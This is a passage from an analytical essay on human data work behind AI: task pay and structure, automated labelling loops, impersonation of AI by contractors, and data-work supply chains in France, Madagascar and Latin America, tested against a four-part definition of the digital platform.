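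Longer tasks can keep the same structure. *MRMR* (2025) tests how well AI systems find relevant material in specialist subjects. Each annotator received about 50 questions in the subject they had studied. For each question, they saw the text and images, the possible answers, the answer marked as correct and an explanation written by AI, then judged whether the marked answer was right. This took ten minutes on average at a base rate of $7 an hour, or about $1.17 a question. The work ran on Turkle, an open-source copy of Mechanical Turk.

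At this price and length, clients tend to replace voting with review. Another person spent four minutes validating each MRMR question, which brought the labour to 14 minutes per question, compared with 50 minutes for five separate answers. But a reviewer who has seen an answer may be swayed by it, so the two judgements are less independent than two votes.

A grading rubric, a list of points for marking an answer, splits the marking into small tasks but leaves the work of writing the question and rubric whole. Suppose a lawyer spends three hours writing a difficult question about ending a lease, together with 12 criteria such as whether the answer states the correct notice period. A person or model marking an answer then makes 12 yes-or-no decisions, so marking 1,000 answers produces 12,000 decisions in the same format.

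A task can also consist of building a practice environment for an AI agent. Someone might build a copy of an accounting program, fill it with fictitious invoices, and ask the agent to find a payment made twice. The agent can try thousands of times, while software records every attempt and checks whether it succeeded. The test of success and the way the agent connects to the program have to be standard, but the builder may take days and can work in any order.

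Whether such work still meets the third criterion depends on which part of the idea matters most. It does not fit Casilli and Posada's description of taskification as reducing activity to the smallest conceivable unit. Fairwork also separates "microwork", which takes seconds or minutes, from longer freelance tasks that require more training. But it notes that platforms usually pay by the piece for both, and the length of a task is a poor guide to how much control the client has. Answering a ten-minute question on a copy of Mechanical Turk has more in common with labelling a photograph than with designing a website as a freelancer.

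A better test is whether the client can specify, assign, time, accept and pay for each unit separately, and whether another qualified person could take it over. The criterion also needs the words "to generate data", because without them it would cover any translator paid by the page, even one translating contracts for people to read rather than writing entries for a training dataset. On this test, comparing answers and checking specialist questions count as taskified. Rubric writing counts if a platform hands out questions in a fixed template with a set time and a reviewer's score. A team that designs its own environment and negotiates a price for it is closer to an ordinary software contractor, even though its product generates data.

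The American survey suggests that expert work can become standardised. One respondent with a doctorate said that a company had recruited specialists in biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees. A business expert who had worked for the platform Outlier had a response marked down by someone without that expertise. Managers advised such workers to raise their average score by doing more good work, because appeals took too much labour. These experts supply knowledge the client needs, but they are judged by the same scoring system as everyone else.

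Longer tasks also make pay less predictable. One former Outlier worker described tasks that allowed two hours to make a model break its rules and paid nothing if the worker failed. If one task in ten goes unpaid, someone who does 1,000 short tasks in a week can expect to lose close to a tenth of their pay every week. Someone who does ten two-hour tasks will lose nothing in about a third of weeks and at least a fifth of their pay in about a quarter of weeks.

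## Using the data to automate the work

Once people have labelled 100,000 photographs "dog" or "no dog", the client can train a model on the labels and use it to label later photographs. The fourth criterion in the definition, "striving toward automation", refers to this use of the data. Casilli and Posada wrote in 2019 that platforms recruit hundreds of millions of people to make automation possible, a few as cheap micro-workers and most as unpaid users.

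A model trained on the first few thousand labels can often label the easier photographs among the rest, so the client does not need to wait for all 100,000.

### The labelling loop

SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's labelling software, has an option that does this. According to AWS's *Automate data labeling*, a help page from the company's cloud division, it works in rounds:

1. The software picks items at random and sends them to people.
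2. It trains a model on some of their labels and holds the others back for testing.
3. The model labels the held-back items and gives each label a confidence score. The software finds the score above which the model matches people's labels often enough.
4. The model labels everything that remains, and the software accepts the labels above that score.
5. People label some of the low-scoring items, and the model trains again on the larger set. The rounds continue until every item has a label or the client's budget runs out.

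For sorting images into categories, "often enough" means at least 95 per cent of the time, and clients cannot change this figure.

Suppose the model labels 70,000 of the dog photographs. Five people judge each of the other 30,000, which takes 150,000 judgements. As a check, five people also judge each of 5 per cent of the photographs the model labelled, which takes another 17,500. If workers are paid 2 cents a judgement and the company also pays Prolific's fee, the job changes as follows.

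| | People label everything | Model labels 70 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgements | 500,000 | 167,500 |
| Working time, at 30 seconds each | 4,167 hours | 1,396 hours |
| Workers' pay | $10,000 | $3,350 |
| Platform's fee | $4,286 | $1,436 |

The check is more useful for measuring the model's error rate than for correcting its errors. If the model is wrong on 5 per cent of its 70,000 photographs, it makes 3,500 errors, and the checkers will see about 175 of them. But their sample is large enough to estimate the error rate to within about 0.7 percentage points, if their own answers are right.

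The 95 per cent figure is also an imperfect measure of accuracy, because it measures agreement with people who make mistakes themselves. In this example a majority of five is right 94.2 per cent of the time. A model that agrees with that majority on 95 per cent of photographs could be right on as few as 89.2 per cent, if the model is wrong whenever they disagree, or as many as 99.2 per cent, if the majority is wrong whenever they disagree.

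The workers' job also gets harder, since the easy photographs go to the model. If each worker is right on 65 per cent of the remaining photographs instead of 80 per cent, the majority answer of five workers is right on only 76.5 per cent. If those photographs also take longer and the client still pays 2 cents, hourly earnings fall.

Amazon's own test shows the same effect. AWS's *Annotate data for less with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth* describes a job that involved drawing boxes on 1,000 photographs of birds. Workers on Mechanical Turk began by labelling 400 chosen at random. The first model was confident enough to label only 27 of the other 600. Workers then labelled 200 more, which the software had picked. After retraining, the model labelled 365, and people labelled the last eight.

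A photograph labelled by people cost the client 26 cents, and one labelled by the model cost 8 cents. People labelled 608 of the 1,000 photographs, so the total was $189.44 instead of $260, a saving of 27 per cent. AWS had advertised savings of up to 70 per cent when it launched the service. The boxes people drew were slightly more accurate on average than the model's. The photographs that the software picked for people to label had about 3.5 boxes each, compared with about two in the random batches, but the client still paid 26 cents per photograph. The price per box therefore fell from about 13 cents to about 7.

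Savings should be larger on bigger jobs, because the first few hundred labels cost the same however many photographs follow. They should also be larger where human labels cost more, and dog labels are cheap. If the client paid 8 cents for each of the model's 70,000 labels, the total bill for the dog photographs, including the platform's fee, would fall from $14,286 to $10,386, which by coincidence is also a saving of 27 per cent. The workers' pay would fall by two-thirds.

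### Three kinds of automation

People use the word "automation" for several changes that affect different groups:

- **Automated labelling:** a model does the data workers' own tasks, as in the loop above.
- **An automated product:** the client's finished system does something that a person would otherwise do, such as recognising the dishes on a canteen tray.
- **Automated management:** software assigns, times and scores the work, as it does on Prolific.

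The definition requires that the product be automated. Casilli and Posada were writing about systems built from users' contributions, such as voice assistants and translation software. The labelling need not be automated, since a client who has people label all 100,000 photographs by hand is still building a dog detector. Automated management comes under the criterion about software as a service. If it also counted here, almost every platform would meet this criterion, because nearly all of them use software to match people or rank offers.

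An automated product doesn't necessarily take anyone's job. Casilli's 2021 article describes how Google pays people through a site called Rater Hub to judge whether search results fit the query. Their judgements improve the search engine, but Google never had staff answering queries by hand. This is another reason to apply the criterion to how the data is used and to treat the effect on jobs as a separate question.

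Uber has used driver data both to manage its service and to develop a product. Casilli says that trip records feed the software that matches drivers with riders and sets prices, and that Uber also used location, transaction and personal data to train self-driving cars. He says it continued to do so after transferring its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up. If that work succeeded, the drivers who supplied the data would lose their jobs.

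Driver data is clearly useful for matching and pricing, but its link to self-driving cars is less clear. Trip records show where passengers want to go and which routes drivers take. A self-driving car also has to recognise pedestrians, and Casilli explains that the examples for this come from the cars' own cameras, with remote workers labelling the images. He repeated the claim about driver data in his 2025 chapter without separating these uses.

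### People in place of the machine

Facebook's assistant M is a well-documented case of AI impersonation. BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* describes how contractors saw the message that the software proposed to send. If it made no sense, they wrote a better one and sent it to the user, which also gave the software a labelled example to learn from.

The contractors answered requests around the clock for more than two years. Facebook hoped to offer M to many more users, but with people still doing up to 70 per cent of the tasks, handling ten times as many requests would have taken roughly ten times as many contractors. Facebook closed the service in 2018 and offered the contractors other roles. At the time it was adding 4,000 content moderators to the 3,500 it already had.

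*The problem with annotation* (Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli, 2023) describes people in a similar position who worked on a French security product. A start-up, called AIView in the paper, adds software to a shop's existing cameras to detect theft and send alerts to staff phones. In 2022 it had about 50 employees and claimed to supply nearly 5,000 cameras in over 100 shops. Three companies in Madagascar and one in Indonesia did its data work.

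Workers in Madagascar said they received clips of six to eight seconds and had less than a minute to decide whether each one showed a theft. Their shifts covered nights and weekends. The clips were only a few seconds old, and when a worker chose "theft" or "suspicious", the shop got an alert. Le Ludec and colleagues concluded that these workers were in effect remote security guards. The researchers suspect that the software only picked out footage with people in it. They inferred this from interviews and did not examine the software, so they could not say how much of the work it did.

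The arrangement produced many alerts. One supermarket manager received one every minute on the first floor and every thirty seconds on the ground floor, and asked AIView to stop sending alerts about shopping bags. The workers in Madagascar also labelled stored clips and checked one another's labels, so AIView may have been trying to automate the job while people did it.

In the same study, a start-up called Automatik had got further with automation. Its canteen till photographs a customer's tray and identifies the dishes. When the software is unsure, it shows the customer three possible dishes to choose from, and if that fails, a canteen employee steps in. This repeats the labelling loop, except that customers handle the doubtful cases unpaid. Workers in Madagascar keep labelling new trays, because canteens introduce new dishes and crockery, and customers put their phones on the trays. Data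 labelling accounts for 1 to 5 per cent of the cost of such projects.

Le Ludec and colleagues conclude that commercial AI lengthens the chain of outsourcing rather than displacing employment by automating service jobs. Their evidence for the longer chain is good, but they did not count jobs in the shops or canteens before and after the AI was introduced, so they cannot rule out displacement. A guard in France who stops watching the screens has lost that task, whether it went to a model or to a worker in Madagascar.

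### Gray and Suri's last mile

In their article *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain* (2017) and their book *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri offer a general explanation for why automated services continue to rely on people. They call it the paradox of automation's last mile. Once software can do a task, companies move on to one it can almost do. People do the part the software can't, and their answers help to improve it until the companies move on again. Each advance therefore ends some human tasks and creates others.

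The history of the website puzzle reCAPTCHA fits this account. In the early 2010s it asked people to type distorted words from scanned books that text-recognition software could not read. According to Casilli, Google replaced the words around 2015 with pictures and asked people to find traffic lights and vehicles in them, which helped the computer vision systems of its sister company Waymo, a developer of self-driving cars. Users were not paid for either task. Luis von Ahn, who invented the puzzle, had described its users as a "workforce" in 2008. By 2010, other companies were paying people to solve such puzzles. Casilli reports that users in Massachusetts brought an unsuccessful class action, which he describes as an attempt to gain recognition as employees.

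Gray and Suri's argument implies that new kinds of human task will keep appearing, but not how much work they will provide. In the dog example, the model cuts the number of human judgements per photograph from five to 1.675, so workers will have as much to do as before only if clients order about 298,500 photographs instead of 100,000. Whether demand grows fast enough to offset such reductions is an empirical question.

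New tasks may also go to different people. Kauffman turned to Mechanical Turk in 2015, when illness made working from home necessary, and writes that such work was marketed to single parents, carers and people with disabilities. People could also write expert grading rubrics from home, but only if they had the expertise.

### What happened to the work

Simple labelling has declined, and Amazon closed Ground Truth and Augmented AI to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk*. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* links the end of Mechanical Turk to AI, but a company can also close a service because it has lost customers to rivals.

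Models now do much of the grading as well. A lawyer might spend three hours on a question and its rubric. Marking 1,000 answers then requires 12,000 decisions, which would take people 100 hours at 30 seconds each. If a model marks the answers and people recheck 5 per cent of its decisions, the rechecking takes five hours, and the human work on the whole job falls from 103 hours to eight.

In some cases models supply the preferences too. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model uses them to judge which of two answers is less harmful. The model's choices then serve as training data. Anthropic still pays people to compare answers, so the method has reduced this work but not ended it.

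These examples support Gray and Suri's point that automation creates new kinds of work, since hardly anyone wrote rubrics or practice environments for AI in 2017. But a few hours of skilled work now replace many hours of simple work, and a client will need far more rubrics before total hours return to their earlier level.

Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, scored freelance tasks in writing, virtual assistance, transcription and software development on how much AI is likely to change them and how much that change threatens workers' income. The scores for change were high in all four fields. The scores for the threat to income were lower, partly because AI can also speed up the tasks that freelancers do unpaid. Latif then surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them. The freelancers reported changes in how they work and growing competition.

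AI contributes to that competition by letting people enter fields they could not work in before. Latif cites Liu and colleagues (2023), who found that freelancers who had worked mainly on text were starting to bid for programming jobs because ChatGPT made coding easier. More people can then compete for each job even if clients post as many jobs as before. However, the Nairobi sample is small, and a survey of working freelancers misses anyone who has already given up freelancing.

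Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, let go just under 10 per cent of its contractors in early 2024, according to Open University Business School's *Flight Deck to Desktop*. The article cites this as evidence that AI can fully automate some tasks, such as basic translations, while skilled linguists still check tone and cultural nuance. A cut at one company doesn't show how many linguists such firms will need in the long run.

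Demand for human data work has not disappeared either. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, reports that AI systems still rely on millions of workers, disproportionately in the Global South, though that figure doesn't show whether the workforce is growing. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why the demand could last. It treats human data work as a permanent input to production, like maintenance, because companies need people to evaluate, audit and update models and handle exceptions. In its model, this work makes AI more reliable at existing tasks and extends it to new ones, so companies have a reason to keep buying the work. This conclusion depends on the assumption that models cannot take over the evaluating and auditing as well.

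### The claims of 2019

Casilli and Posada described the AI of their time as generally "narrow", meaning that each system did one kind of thing, and as relying on "shallow" statistical methods. They argued that AI systems were not replacing people, because the systems needed people to exist and overcome their limitations. In 2021 Casilli added that current methods could not achieve human-level AI and that automated systems would never be "fully" automated.

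These descriptions date from the period of Siri, Alexa and M. A single general-purpose model can now write, translate and program, and as an agent it can use a web browser to complete a task. Casilli wrote in 2021 that self-driving cars still needed someone actively involved in the driving, but Waymo now carries paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The word "shallow" was already out of date in 2019. Casilli and Posada took it from a 2012 article, and ImageNet helped to establish deep learning that same year.

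The argument about replacement was weak even when the description was accurate, because a system can depend on some people and replace others. The people who labelled ImageNet did so once, and developers have reused the labels ever since. Casilli's comparison with cash machines is better. Banks employed more tellers after introducing the machines, which made branches cheaper to open. But this shows only that automation sometimes leaves employment higher, not whether AI will.

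The claim that work is "never fully automated" is hard to disprove, because every system needs some human attention. Automatic lifts still need mechanics, but they put most lift attendants out of work. A more useful question is how many hours of human work go into each photograph, trip or answer, and whether that number is falling.

Researchers still point to AI's dependence on human workers. Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, describe AI as deeply reliant on poorly paid people who label data, moderate content and check facts. Rani and Dhir, in *The Artificial Intelligence illusion*, write that AI is less about replacing people than about relying on them. This reliance is well documented, but transcribers and translators cannot tell from it whether they will have work next year.

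### Observing an aim

Patents are one kind of evidence that a company intends to automate. Constantinides and Quercia (2025) report that automation dominated in their analysis of 24,758 AI-related patents filed over a decade. Filing a patent costs money, so it is a better sign of intent than an advertisement. But these patents cover AI in general, not just platforms, and a company may never use what it has patented.

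Changes in the human share of the work are better evidence. In Amazon's bird test, the model labelled 27 photographs in one round and 365 in the next. If AIView could show that workers in Madagascar judged half as many clips per camera as a year earlier, its claim to be automating would be credible. A company that tries to automate and fails, as Facebook did with M, would still not pass this test.

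The client and the platform may also want different things. Uber would save the cost of drivers if cars drove themselves, but a marketplace that charges a percentage of workers' pay loses money when its clients automate. In the dog example, its fee falls from $4,286 to $1,436. Such a marketplace has a reason to hope that automation takes a long time, even though its clients are striving toward it. Counting only the owner's aim could therefore exclude many marketplaces for data work.

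Some platforms show little interest in automating the work itself. Etsy's software ranks goods for shoppers, but its sellers appeal to buyers because they make things by hand. Etsy fails the criterion under the narrower reading, which requires an automated product, but would meet it if automated management also counted.

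## Platforms and firms in the AI supply chains of France, Madagascar and Venezuela

An AI company that needs photographs labelled can buy the work from individuals working at home or from another company's employees in an office, and either group may live on another continent. A definition of the digital platform has to cover both arrangements or explain why it excludes one. Tubaro and colleagues studied which kinds of organisation supply data work to AI producers and why clients choose one kind over another, and their findings led them to loosen the first part of the definition.

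### Where the researchers looked

The researchers began in France in 2018, expecting supply chains to follow language, because a French voice assistant needs French speech. They found that French technology companies were buying data work in poorer French-speaking countries as well as at home. From 2020 to 2022 they therefore studied Madagascar, a former French colony where 26 per cent of people speak French, and then Spanish-speaking workers in Europe and Latin America.

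| Place | Questionnaires | Interviews | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 908 | 92 | Mostly users of one French platform, with some technology companies and suppliers |
| Madagascar | 294 | 215 | 180 workers, plus managers and others; visits to four companies in the capital, Antananarivo |
| Egypt | None | Managers of three companies | Data-work firms in Cairo |
| Spain and Latin America | 2,428 | 58 | Users of two international platforms |

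Only part of that sample came from Venezuela, the main case in the last row. Casilli, Tubaro and colleagues (2024, *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence*), who draw on the same research programme, put the Venezuelan share at 283 questionnaires and 19 interviews.

Tubaro and colleagues recruited platform users in France and Latin America but mostly went to companies in Madagascar, so their findings in each country depend partly on how they recruited. In Egypt, they met three company managers and described small firms serving clients in China and the Gulf. *Data Work in Egypt* instead focuses on independent providers on international platforms such as Microworkers and Clickworker, and describes them as the majority of data workers. Tubaro and colleagues accept that their data do not allow a strict comparison between countries, and use each case to show how one arrangement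 works.

### Three arrangements

They describe these arrangements using a distinction from economic sociology between arm's-length and embedded ties. An arm's-length tie is an impersonal deal between parties with no earlier connection, each looking for the best price. An embedded tie lasts longer, and the parties trust each other, share information and solve problems together. A company that suddenly needs twice as many labels is better off with arm's-length ties, because it can add strangers quickly. Embedded ties are more useful when the instructions are unclear and somebody has to work them out with the client. Workers can also be embedded, through lasting relations with an employer and colleagues.

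The French participants mostly used a Paris platform called FouleFactory, later renamed Yappers, which accepted only residents of France. They recorded their voices, removed identifying details from CVs and tagged objects in pictures. Most worked from home and had no contact with clients or one another. Just over two-thirds had another job, and few did data work full-time, because it paid too little and too irregularly for the French cost of living. Casilli and colleagues report that more than one in five lived below the poverty line, although platforms advertised the work as a leisurely way to earn extra money.

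FouleFactory opened as a French equivalent of Mechanical Turk but moved towards a managed service. Clickworker and Appen, which also began as self-service marketplaces, have increasingly offered to train and supervise groups of workers for particular projects. A platform can therefore become more like a firm or more like a market while staying in the same line of business.

In Madagascar, internet connections cost too much for most people to work from home. Small and medium-sized companies hire workers, give them a computer and an employment contract, and take orders mainly from French clients. These companies grew out of an older trade in services such as call centres, which Malagasy firms had sold to foreign companies since the 1990s. Clients use the companies for large or confidential jobs, and the relationship can last a few years.

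Pay in these companies was steadier than on a marketplace and comparable with other outsourcing jobs in the country, but it was not very secure. Casilli and colleagues found that about half of workers' pay was a bonus tied to performance. Contracts were often short because foreign demand fluctuated. Payments came late, and wages lagged behind inflation. Three-quarters of the workers had a higher-education degree, and most hoped to move on to a job that matched it.

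Some Malagasy operations were much less formal. Workers with a good reputation on international marketplaces won tasks there and passed them to relatives and friends, who did them in living rooms or cybercafes without being anyone's employees.

Venezuelans sold their work individually, as the French did, but to clients overseas. Their currency had collapsed, and international platforms paid in dollars. They often got the lowest-paid tasks, such as liking and sharing social media posts, or solving captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Captchas usually paid $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. At ten seconds a puzzle, a thousand takes about 2.8 hours, which works out to 18 to 54 cents an hour. Taking selfies for a face-recognition dataset paid $3 to $5 a set, but people worried about how else their pictures might be used.

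One platform limited Venezuelans to 10 per cent of the tasks in its international projects because it wanted a more varied workforce and considered Venezuelan work poor. Those who submitted too slowly found no tasks left. If three-quarters of a platform's workers were Venezuelan, as was nearly the case on some platforms, such a rule would leave each of them with, on average, one task for every 27 that a worker from elsewhere received. Tubaro and colleagues blame the quality problems on power cuts, slow connections and old computers. The quota was temporary, and some workers wrote scripts to get round it.

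Venezuelan workers had weak ties to their clients but strong ties to each other. Families and neighbours did data work together, and people traded advice in Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram groups. French workers, who had better equipment and other income, mostly worked alone and saw little reason to spend time learning from others.

### One job, five companies

One French worker, whose job fits none of these descriptions, checked whether a voice assistant had interpreted its users' requests correctly. An American technology company bought this work through a Chinese platform. The platform advertised the job on a Japanese website and used a Spanish subcontractor to recruit workers, while another contractor in Italy managed the work day to day.

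Tubaro and colleagues call such arrangements "deep labour" because the layers of companies reminded them of the layers of a neural network in deep learning. Tubaro had developed the underlying idea earlier. *Disembedded or Deeply Embedded?* (2021) contrasts marketplaces, which leave workers on their own, with chains of outsourcing companies, whose ties of ownership and control constrain workers more tightly.

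In the French case, contracts between companies split up decisions that a single employer would make. The Spanish company chose the worker, the Italian one supervised, and the American one needed the transcripts to meet its standards. Companies in such chains provide training, monitoring and support, as an employer would, but do not employ the worker in the strict sense. A worker who thought a payment was wrong would have to find out which of five companies, in five countries, could correct it.

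This is one worker's job, and Tubaro and colleagues do not estimate how many others resemble it. They found similar layers of intermediaries in Venezuela, but these handled money. To turn dollars earned online into cash, workers went through online financial companies, individual brokers and black-market dealers, and they paid the fees and bore the risk.

### Which work goes to which supplier

Before the fieldwork, Tubaro and colleagues expected arm's-length ties to suit AI preparation, especially data generation, and embedded ties to suit verification and impersonation. They found preparation in all three countries, while verification and impersonation mostly took place in firms or layered chains.

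Clients need to trust people who see confidential information or learn how a proprietary system works. Workers who check a voice assistant, for example, hear customers and the assistant's mistakes, whereas workers who read a sentence aloud learn nothing valuable about the client.

Quality also means different things in different jobs. Suppose a company wants 10,000 speech recordings. A thousand people reading ten sentences each will provide more accents and voices than ten people reading a thousand each, and a marketplace can supply the thousand people. If the company instead wants 10,000 transcripts checked against one set of rules, a small trained team with a supervisor will probably be more consistent.

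Another risk of impersonation is that customers who learn of it may call it fraud. According to Tubaro and colleagues, a firm can offer its staff steadier contracts in return for their discretion, while a chain of suppliers spreads the liability.

Some of the researchers' own evidence does not fit this pattern. Malagasy staff updated maps for military use, which is preparation, but the client needed a company it could trust with sensitive data. In Madagascar the researchers saw verification only in formal companies, as they expected, but they saw impersonation in informal ones too. If clients needed secure contracts to keep impersonation secret, they probably would not have used an operation that relied on favours between friends.

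The team's earlier French study also complicates the pattern. Tubaro, Casilli and Coville interviewed three African workers who checked scanned documents for French clients through IsAHit, a Paris platform, so verification does not always require a firm with an office. Impersonation also happens on marketplaces, since Amazon openly sold Mechanical Turk as "artificial artificial intelligence". How much a client has to hide or protect seems to predict its choice of supplier better than the stage of AI production does.

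Local conditions also make the reasons hard to separate. French companies may send impersonation work to Malagasy firms because they want discretion, or because firms are the main way to hire French speakers in a country where few people can afford to work online from home. Clients' claims about quality don't settle the matter, since clients cited quality to justify stable contracts in Madagascar and platforms cited it to justify restricting Venezuelans.

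### The same platforms in other Latin American countries

Workers who use the same marketplace can depend on it to very different degrees. For *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) gave nearly the same questionnaire to workers in Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela. They recruited all the Brazilians through Microworkers, and the others through Microworkers and Clickworker.

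| | Argentina | Brazil | Venezuela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 220 | 477 | 214 |
| Women | 30% | 64% | 36% |
| University degree | 41% | 43% | 63% |
| Data work is the main income | 31% | 34% | 75% |
| More than 20 tasks a month | 19% | 11% | 51% |
| Average monthly earnings | $83 | $112 | $70 |
| Earnings go on necessities | 20% | 34% | 68% |

Argentine data workers mostly wanted dollars to save. Inflation was reducing the value of their wages, and in 2022 the financial exchange rate was on average 98 per cent above the official one, so a worker who converted dollars at the official rate got about half as many pesos. Profiting from the work took some financial skill and informal contacts, which favoured young, educated men. In Brazil, where the economy was more stable, data work attracted people with few other options, many of them mothers. Women there spent almost 40 per cent more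 time than men on housework and care, and they tended to fit data tasks into short intervals during the day.

Many Venezuelan respondents had trained in engineering or computing and used those skills to get round bad equipment and tough competition. The researchers write that even the smallest tasks compared favourably with local wages. Their averages only partly support this, since data work brought in an average of $70 a month, about half the average Venezuelan wage of $138. Data work probably paid better than local jobs mainly for people on the lowest wages or those who did a great deal of it.

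These differences limit what a platform's position between market and firm can explain. An Argentine with a salary and a Venezuelan without one may accept the same task at the same price and terms, but only the Argentine can easily refuse it.

Latin America also has firms like those in Madagascar. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) studied an annotation company in Buenos Aires and another in Sofia, Bulgaria. Both practised "impact sourcing", hiring people from poor and vulnerable groups to do outsourced work. The paper contrasts the form of employment at these companies with the contractor model that prevails in data annotation. Argentina therefore has both arrangements, which a survey of Microworkers users could not have revealed.

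### A firm, a marketplace or anything in between

After this fieldwork, Tubaro and colleagues proposed rewording the first criterion as "platforms can be firms, marketplaces or anything in between". They kept the other three, which they found in every arrangement they studied.

Casilli and Posada claimed that each platform combines features of a market and an enterprise. The new wording instead describes platforms as a group, in which some resemble markets, some resemble firms and others lie between. This summarises the fieldwork accurately, but it is a weak criterion, because a car factory and a street market would both meet it. Only the other three criteria do much to distinguish platforms from other organisations.

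Read literally, the new criterion might still exclude groups that run on neither prices nor orders, such as the volunteers who write Wikipedia. But then it might also exclude some of the informal operations in Madagascar, which Tubaro and colleagues clearly mean to include. Relatives who share out tasks in a living room look more like one of Powell's networks, held together by trust and favours, than like a market, a firm or a mixture of the two.

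The marketplaces in the study already fit the older wording. The platform that capped Venezuelans' share of its tasks was a mixture of market and firm, because buyers make that decision themselves in a pure market. The Malagasy companies are harder to fit because their internal organisation is not such a mixture. They have managers, offices and employment contracts, and they check and supervise the work themselves.

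The older description of a platform as a mix of market and firm could apply to the whole supply chain instead of a single company, but it would still not distinguish data work from textile manufacturing. Casilli and colleagues report that French clients controlled the work so tightly that few middle-management jobs were left for Malagasy staff. They describe the result as a "quasi-employee" relationship without an employer's obligations under French law. The chain therefore mixes market and firm, since a commercial contract connects two companies and the client's instructions pass down to the workers. A clothing brand that specifies every seam to a factory it does not own has the same kind of relationship.

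Calling the Malagasy companies platforms is of doubtful use. TelesourcIA, which the Pulitzer Center describes as one of the oldest annotation companies in Antananarivo, dates from 2015 and can employ up to 300 people. The best argument for a broad definition is that researchers who looked only at marketplaces would miss its workers, who do much the same tasks as people on Clickworker and help build the same kinds of systems. Clients can choose between the two kinds of supplier, and each affects the other's prices.

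But "supplier of data work" would serve that purpose just as well without suggesting that the workers lack an employer. Many Malagasy companies also sell telephone support and remote sales. Under the broad definition, one of them could be a platform when it labels images for a French start-up and an ordinary company when it answers the start-up's phones, even if the same managers oversaw both. Tubaro herself, in her 2026 introduction, writes of "platforms and BPOs" (business process outsourcing companies). Calling a company a platform seems justified only where software manages its staff.

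### Outsiders whatever their contract

Tubaro and colleagues argue that all data workers lose out, employed or not, because they are outside the companies that earn most of the money from AI. Much of the research on data work instead traces low pay and insecurity to the lack of an employment contract.

Their argument starts from the fact that AI producers keep the work they consider central, such as designing models, and outsource the rest. The people who do the outsourced work must still meet the producer's standards, but they cannot easily claim a share of its profits. Data work can also cross borders, so a producer can choose among suppliers in many countries.

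Researchers disagree about whether poor countries benefit from joining global value chains, the sequences of companies in different countries that together make a product. Some expect a poor country to start with simple work and move up to better-paid stages. Milberg and Winkler (2013), whom Tubaro and colleagues cite, reply that a few powerful buyers can keep more suppliers in competition than they need, which holds down the prices suppliers receive. The political economist Benjamin Selwyn uses the term "global poverty chains" for chains in which companies in rich countries pay some workers less than they need to live on. Tubaro and colleagues side with the critics and compare AI with consumer electronics and textiles.

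Their best evidence comes from Madagascar, where workers have the contracts that French and Venezuelan workers lack. Malagasy workers still faced short contracts, late payment and a shortage of better jobs to move into. Malgwi, Mathenge and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, also describe precarious conditions among workers at outsourcing companies, though they surveyed only 81 people and designed the questionnaire around unions' organising goals.

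Even if all this is true, the low pay could have another explanation. Employers usually pay what they must to attract workers, even when they can afford more, and Malagasy data workers earned about as much as others in the local outsourcing industry. On this view, their pay is low because wages in Madagascar are low, and it would stay low if a French AI company hired them directly at local rates. Testing this would require comparing people inside an AI company with people outside it who do the same data work in the same place, but the study included only outside data workers. Tubaro and colleagues also expected low pay regardless of status before they began, and they acknowledge that case studies are not well suited to testing causes.

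Malagasy employees had equipment, colleagues, some training and steadier pay, which Venezuelan workers had to do without or arrange for themselves. This evidence suggests that employment by a small supplier improves data workers' conditions but gives them no power over the AI producer at the top of the chain.

The fieldwork ended in 2022, when simple labelling made up more of the work than it does now. Newer kinds of data work could better test the claim about exclusion. A lawyer who writes grading rubrics through a platform is as much an outsider to the AI company as an annotator in Antananarivo, and has no more claim on its profits. If such specialists can earn good pay, then scarce skills and other job offers protect outsiders too, and exclusion does not fully explain why annotators earn so little.

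## Today's data-work companies measured against the four criteria

The industry has changed a good deal since Tubaro and colleagues finished their fieldwork in 2022. Amazon has closed Mechanical Turk, Meta has invested in Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, and AI developers now pay specialists to judge models' answers in addition to paying crowds to sort photographs. James Muldoon and colleagues argued in *A Typology of Artificial Intelligence Data Work* (2024) that words such as "ghost work" and "crowdwork" hide differences in how organisations run this labour. A good definition of the platform should make those differences clear.

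An outsider can test a company against each criterion. A company mixes market and firm if, within one working relationship, it makes some decisions and leaves others to the parties. It puts people to work through software if the software assigns, times or scores their work. The third criterion requires separate units of work that each produce data, and the fourth requires that someone use the data to build or correct an automated system.

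### Mechanical Turk

On paper, Mechanical Turk was a pure market. Under Amazon's *Participation Agreement*, the site was only "a venue" where clients requested tasks and workers performed them. Amazon disclaimed any control over task quality or pay and refused to settle disputes. Workers were independent contractors, responsible for obeying legal limits on their own working hours. Clients set the pay and the number of workers for each task, according to AWS's *Amazon Mechanical Turk core concepts*.

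Amazon still kept several powers that the owner of an ordinary marketplace would not have. Neither side could move tasks off the site without Amazon's permission. According to Amazon's help pages, it limited how many tasks a worker could do in a day and held back newcomers' earnings for at least ten days. It also used statistical models to pick "Master Workers", who could take jobs closed to everyone else, and workers could not apply for this status. According to 404 Media's *Amazon Turkers Who Train AI Say They're Locked Out of Their Work*, a workers' rights group reported that at least dozens of people had suddenly lost access to their accounts, and some of them to money they had already earned.

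By the time the site closed, the agreement allowed clients to reject work only for "good cause". Since Amazon would not settle disputes, this rule depended largely on the client's goodwill. The agreement gave clients ownership of the answers as soon as a worker had performed the task, with no exception for work they then refused to pay for.

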